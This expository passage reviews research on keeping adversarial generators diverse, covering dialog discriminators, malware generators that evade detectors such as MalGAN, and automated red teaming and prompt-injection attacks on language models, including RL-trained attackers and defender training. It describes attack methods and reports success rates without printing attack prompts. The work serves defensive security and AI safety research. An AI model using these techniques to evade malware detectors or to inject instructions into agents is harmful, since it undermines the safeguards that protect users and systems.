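Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show both the problem and a remedy in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*. They wanted a discriminator that could score chatbots automatically by telling human replies from machine-generated ones. They trained a generator to produce replies that the discriminator would take for human, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that receive a high reward. They then trained the discriminator on those replies and repeated the cycle.

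With a single discriminator, the generator found one pattern that worked in most conversations, whatever the other person had said. Gao and colleagues call this mode collapse. They argue that because the examples were so similar, adversarial training was inefficient and the discriminator became less robust.

Their remedy was to add a second classifier, trained to tell a conversation's real reply from a randomly chosen one. The generator's reward then depended on both scores:

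$$s = \sqrt{s_{\text{human}} \times s_{\text{relevant}}}$$

A reply that scores 0.9 for seeming human but 0.1 for relevance gets only 0.3 overall, so a generator can no longer score well by giving the same reply every time. The researchers also varied how randomly the generator chose its words.

The table gives the accuracy of four discriminators on replies from different sources. Guessing would give about 0.5. The GAN-style version continued training the same generator and used only its latest replies, while the other two adversarial versions restarted the generator each round and kept all earlier replies.

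| Source of the replies | No adversarial training | GAN-style | Without diversity measures | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines copied from the conversation | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.967 |
| DialoGPT, most likely reply | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.632 | 0.877 |
| DialoGPT, random sampling | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.597 | 0.695 |
| Adversarially trained generator, worst case | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.853 |
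| GPT-3, most likely reply | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.732 | 0.857 |
| GPT-3, random sampling | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Without the diversity measures, adversarial training reduced the discriminator's accuracy on copied lines from 0.977 to 0.550 because the training examples were too narrow. The full method preserved the discriminator's ability to handle copied lines and did much better against the adversarially trained generator.

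The full method's final score includes the second classifier's output, so some of the improvement may come from that classifier and not from more varied training. But the classifier can't easily explain the result for copied lines, because those lines are relevant to the conversation and it scores them highly.

### Retraining malware detectors

Researchers have run similar tests of GANs against malware detectors, which classify programs as harmful or harmless. Hu and Tan (2017) tested a generator called MalGAN in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. One detector caught about 95% of the original malware in the test set but only 0.2% of the generated versions. After retraining on generated examples, it caught 100% of them. Hu and Tan then retrained the generator, and the detector caught none. They alternated the two steps ten times and got the same result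 each time.

Other researchers found MalGAN less dependable. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports that it evaded detection 77% of the time on one dataset, but that the detector correctly classified every MalGAN example in another test.

In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) compared MalGAN with two later generators. They retrained five kinds of detector until each caught 100% of the generated examples, then retrained the generators. The table shows the percentage of new examples that each detector caught.

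| Detector | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN | Mal-D2GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.96 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Decision tree | 36.90 | 20.07 | 0.88 |
| AdaBoost | 20.72 | 14.37 | 0.00 |
| Gradient boosting | 43.61 | 100 | 0.00 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 87.29 | 11.14 | 14.66 |

In 12 of the 15 combinations, the detector caught fewer than half of the new examples, so the generators usually recovered. But Mal-LSGAN did not recover at all against two detectors. MalGAN also recovered less against a random forest, which caught 17% of its new examples, than it did in Hu and Tan's work, where the same kind of detector caught 0%.

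Perfect detection after retraining is therefore poor evidence that a detector is secure. These experiments don't show that low diversity is the reason, because neither Hu and Tan nor Hoang and colleagues measured how varied the generated examples were. A generator could recover by finding a new weakness each time. If the detector trained only on the latest examples, the generator could also recover by switching back and forth between two old weaknesses. Running each new batch through earlier versions of the detector would help distinguish these cases.

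Ding, Thakur and Li argue in *AdvFoolGen* that most attacks produce examples that cluster in a small region, which makes them easy to stop by retraining the classifier. They designed a generator whose images spread more widely. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack that optimises each image separately fooled the classifier on 100% of images before retraining and 9.2% afterwards, close to the classifier's ordinary error rate of 7.6%. Their generator fooled the classifier less often at first, on 68.5% to 78.4% of images, but still fooled it on 27.3% to 58.1% after retraining.

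This comparison favours AdvFoolGen in two ways. Ding and colleagues retrained the classifier on only 5,000 of AdvFoolGen's images, but for the other attacks they used as many adversarial images as there were originals, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. AdvFoolGen's images were also so distorted that the researchers gave them a separate class label and counted any other answer as an error, even when the classifier named the class of the original photograph.

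### Repetition in language-model testing

Developers of language models look for faults by red teaming, or attacking their own system before others do. They often automate this by training one language model to write prompts that make another misbehave. If the reward depends only on success, the linearity argument for perturbation generators also applies, and the attacking model maximises its reward by repeating its most effective prompt.

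According to *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), once an attacker model finds a few prompts that work, training reinforces them and the model misses others that would work equally well. Much of the target's bad behaviour therefore goes untested. The paper adds a novelty reward, which is higher for prompts that differ from those the attacker has already written. Repeating a prompt lowers its reward, so no single prompt stays the best choice. On a text-completion task, the resulting attacker drew about as many toxic responses as attackers trained without this reward, but with more varied prompts. On instruction-following tasks, it drew more toxic responses than they did.

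Hong and colleagues also found that randomness alone did little to increase coverage. An attacker can choose evenly among a few very different prompts and still miss most prompts that would work.

A novelty reward is useful only if it measures the right kind of difference. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that an attacker could score well on standard diversity measures while relying on a small set of tactics. They first had a language model generate many different goals, then rewarded the attacker for pursuing each goal in a style unlike its earlier attempts. They report that this made the attacks considerably more varied while keeping them highly effective.

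According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), diversity rewards based on past prompts become less effective as training continues. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on others. But with some other settings, it made training collapse completely, and the researchers could not explain why.

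### Whether varied attacks produce better defences

Training against an attacker that uses only a few strategies may leave a language model poorly prepared for unfamiliar attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together. The best defender reduced attack success from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of attacks in a different style. The attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference. They tried two methods of keeping the attacker's choice of words more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

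He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *PIPETTE*, a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They collected successful attacks with two existing methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and with their own, also called PIPETTE. They then trained two models to resist each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating good responses, and tested the models with three attacks not used in training. The table shows the percentage of training tasks on which each method found a successful attack, followed by the success rate of the strongest new attack after defensive training.

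| Measurement | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: training tasks with a successful attack | 33.4 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-4B: new attacks, after reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B: new attacks, after imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-8B: training tasks with a successful attack | 25.2 | 27.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama-8B: new attacks, after reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
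| Llama-8B: new attacks, after imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

A more successful attacker doesn't necessarily provide better training data. PISmith found successful attacks on more tasks than RL-Hammer did, but its attacks produced a weaker defence in three of the four settings. Two of those differences are tiny. The test had only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 points. The third difference, 47.5% against 27.5%, is eight tasks.

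Both older methods already encouraged variety, but in wording or word choice, so an attacker could rephrase the same strategy. PIPETTE instead keeps a list of the strategies it has found and adds a reward for successful attacks that the list doesn't explain:

$$r = \text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

Success is 1 or 0, and E ranges from 0, when the known strategies explain nothing about the attack, to 1, when they explain it fully. The list keeps old strategies, so the attacker can't earn this reward by returning to one it has abandoned.

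For Qwen3-4B, the strategies PIPETTE found scored about 0.60 on average for how well they explained one set of new attacks, compared with 0.20 for RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE's attacks also led to the strongest defence in all four settings. PIPETTE collected more attacks than the other methods, which may have helped, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result. PISmith collected 7,132 attacks on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer 4,282, yet after reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was much easier to attack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

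### Finding flaws one at a time

A narrow generator is still useful to a defender, because a single confirmed error proves that a flaw exists. The defender can also fix that flaw, retrain the generator and look for another flaw. In the ten-region example, if every round finds one new region and every fix lasts, eight more rounds are enough to find the rest. Hu and Tan found over ten rounds that a generator can keep succeeding after repeated fixes, and Dunn and colleagues found the same with images.

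This approach works only if the generator can reach the remaining regions and retraining makes it move on to them. The defence must also keep resisting earlier attacks as it is retrained on new ones. Gao and colleagues' GAN-style discriminator forgot earlier attacks because it trained only on the latest replies. Keeping the old replies wasn't enough. The version without diversity measures kept them and faced a newly trained generator in every round, but its worst-case accuracy was still only 0.350.

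*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether updating the defender keeps an attacker varied. After 12 rounds of training, the attacker facing a fixed defender retained 50% of its original variety, while the one facing a defender that was also learning retained 89%. After 24 rounds, the figures were 52% and 55%. In this experiment, which had one run per condition, updating the defender delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

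The defender's updates were small, and more than half of the attacks in training still succeeded against it near the end, so there was little pressure on the attacker to change the attacks that worked. Tava notes that the results don't show what more extensive defender training would do. A defence that fully fixed each flaw might force the attacker to find new ones.

A developer who works this way also has to decide when to stop. If a round finds no flaws, there may be none left, or the generator may be unable to produce attacks that expose those that remain. Testing with attacks from a different source can help show which is true. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-3, and He and colleagues did it with attacks they had kept out of training.
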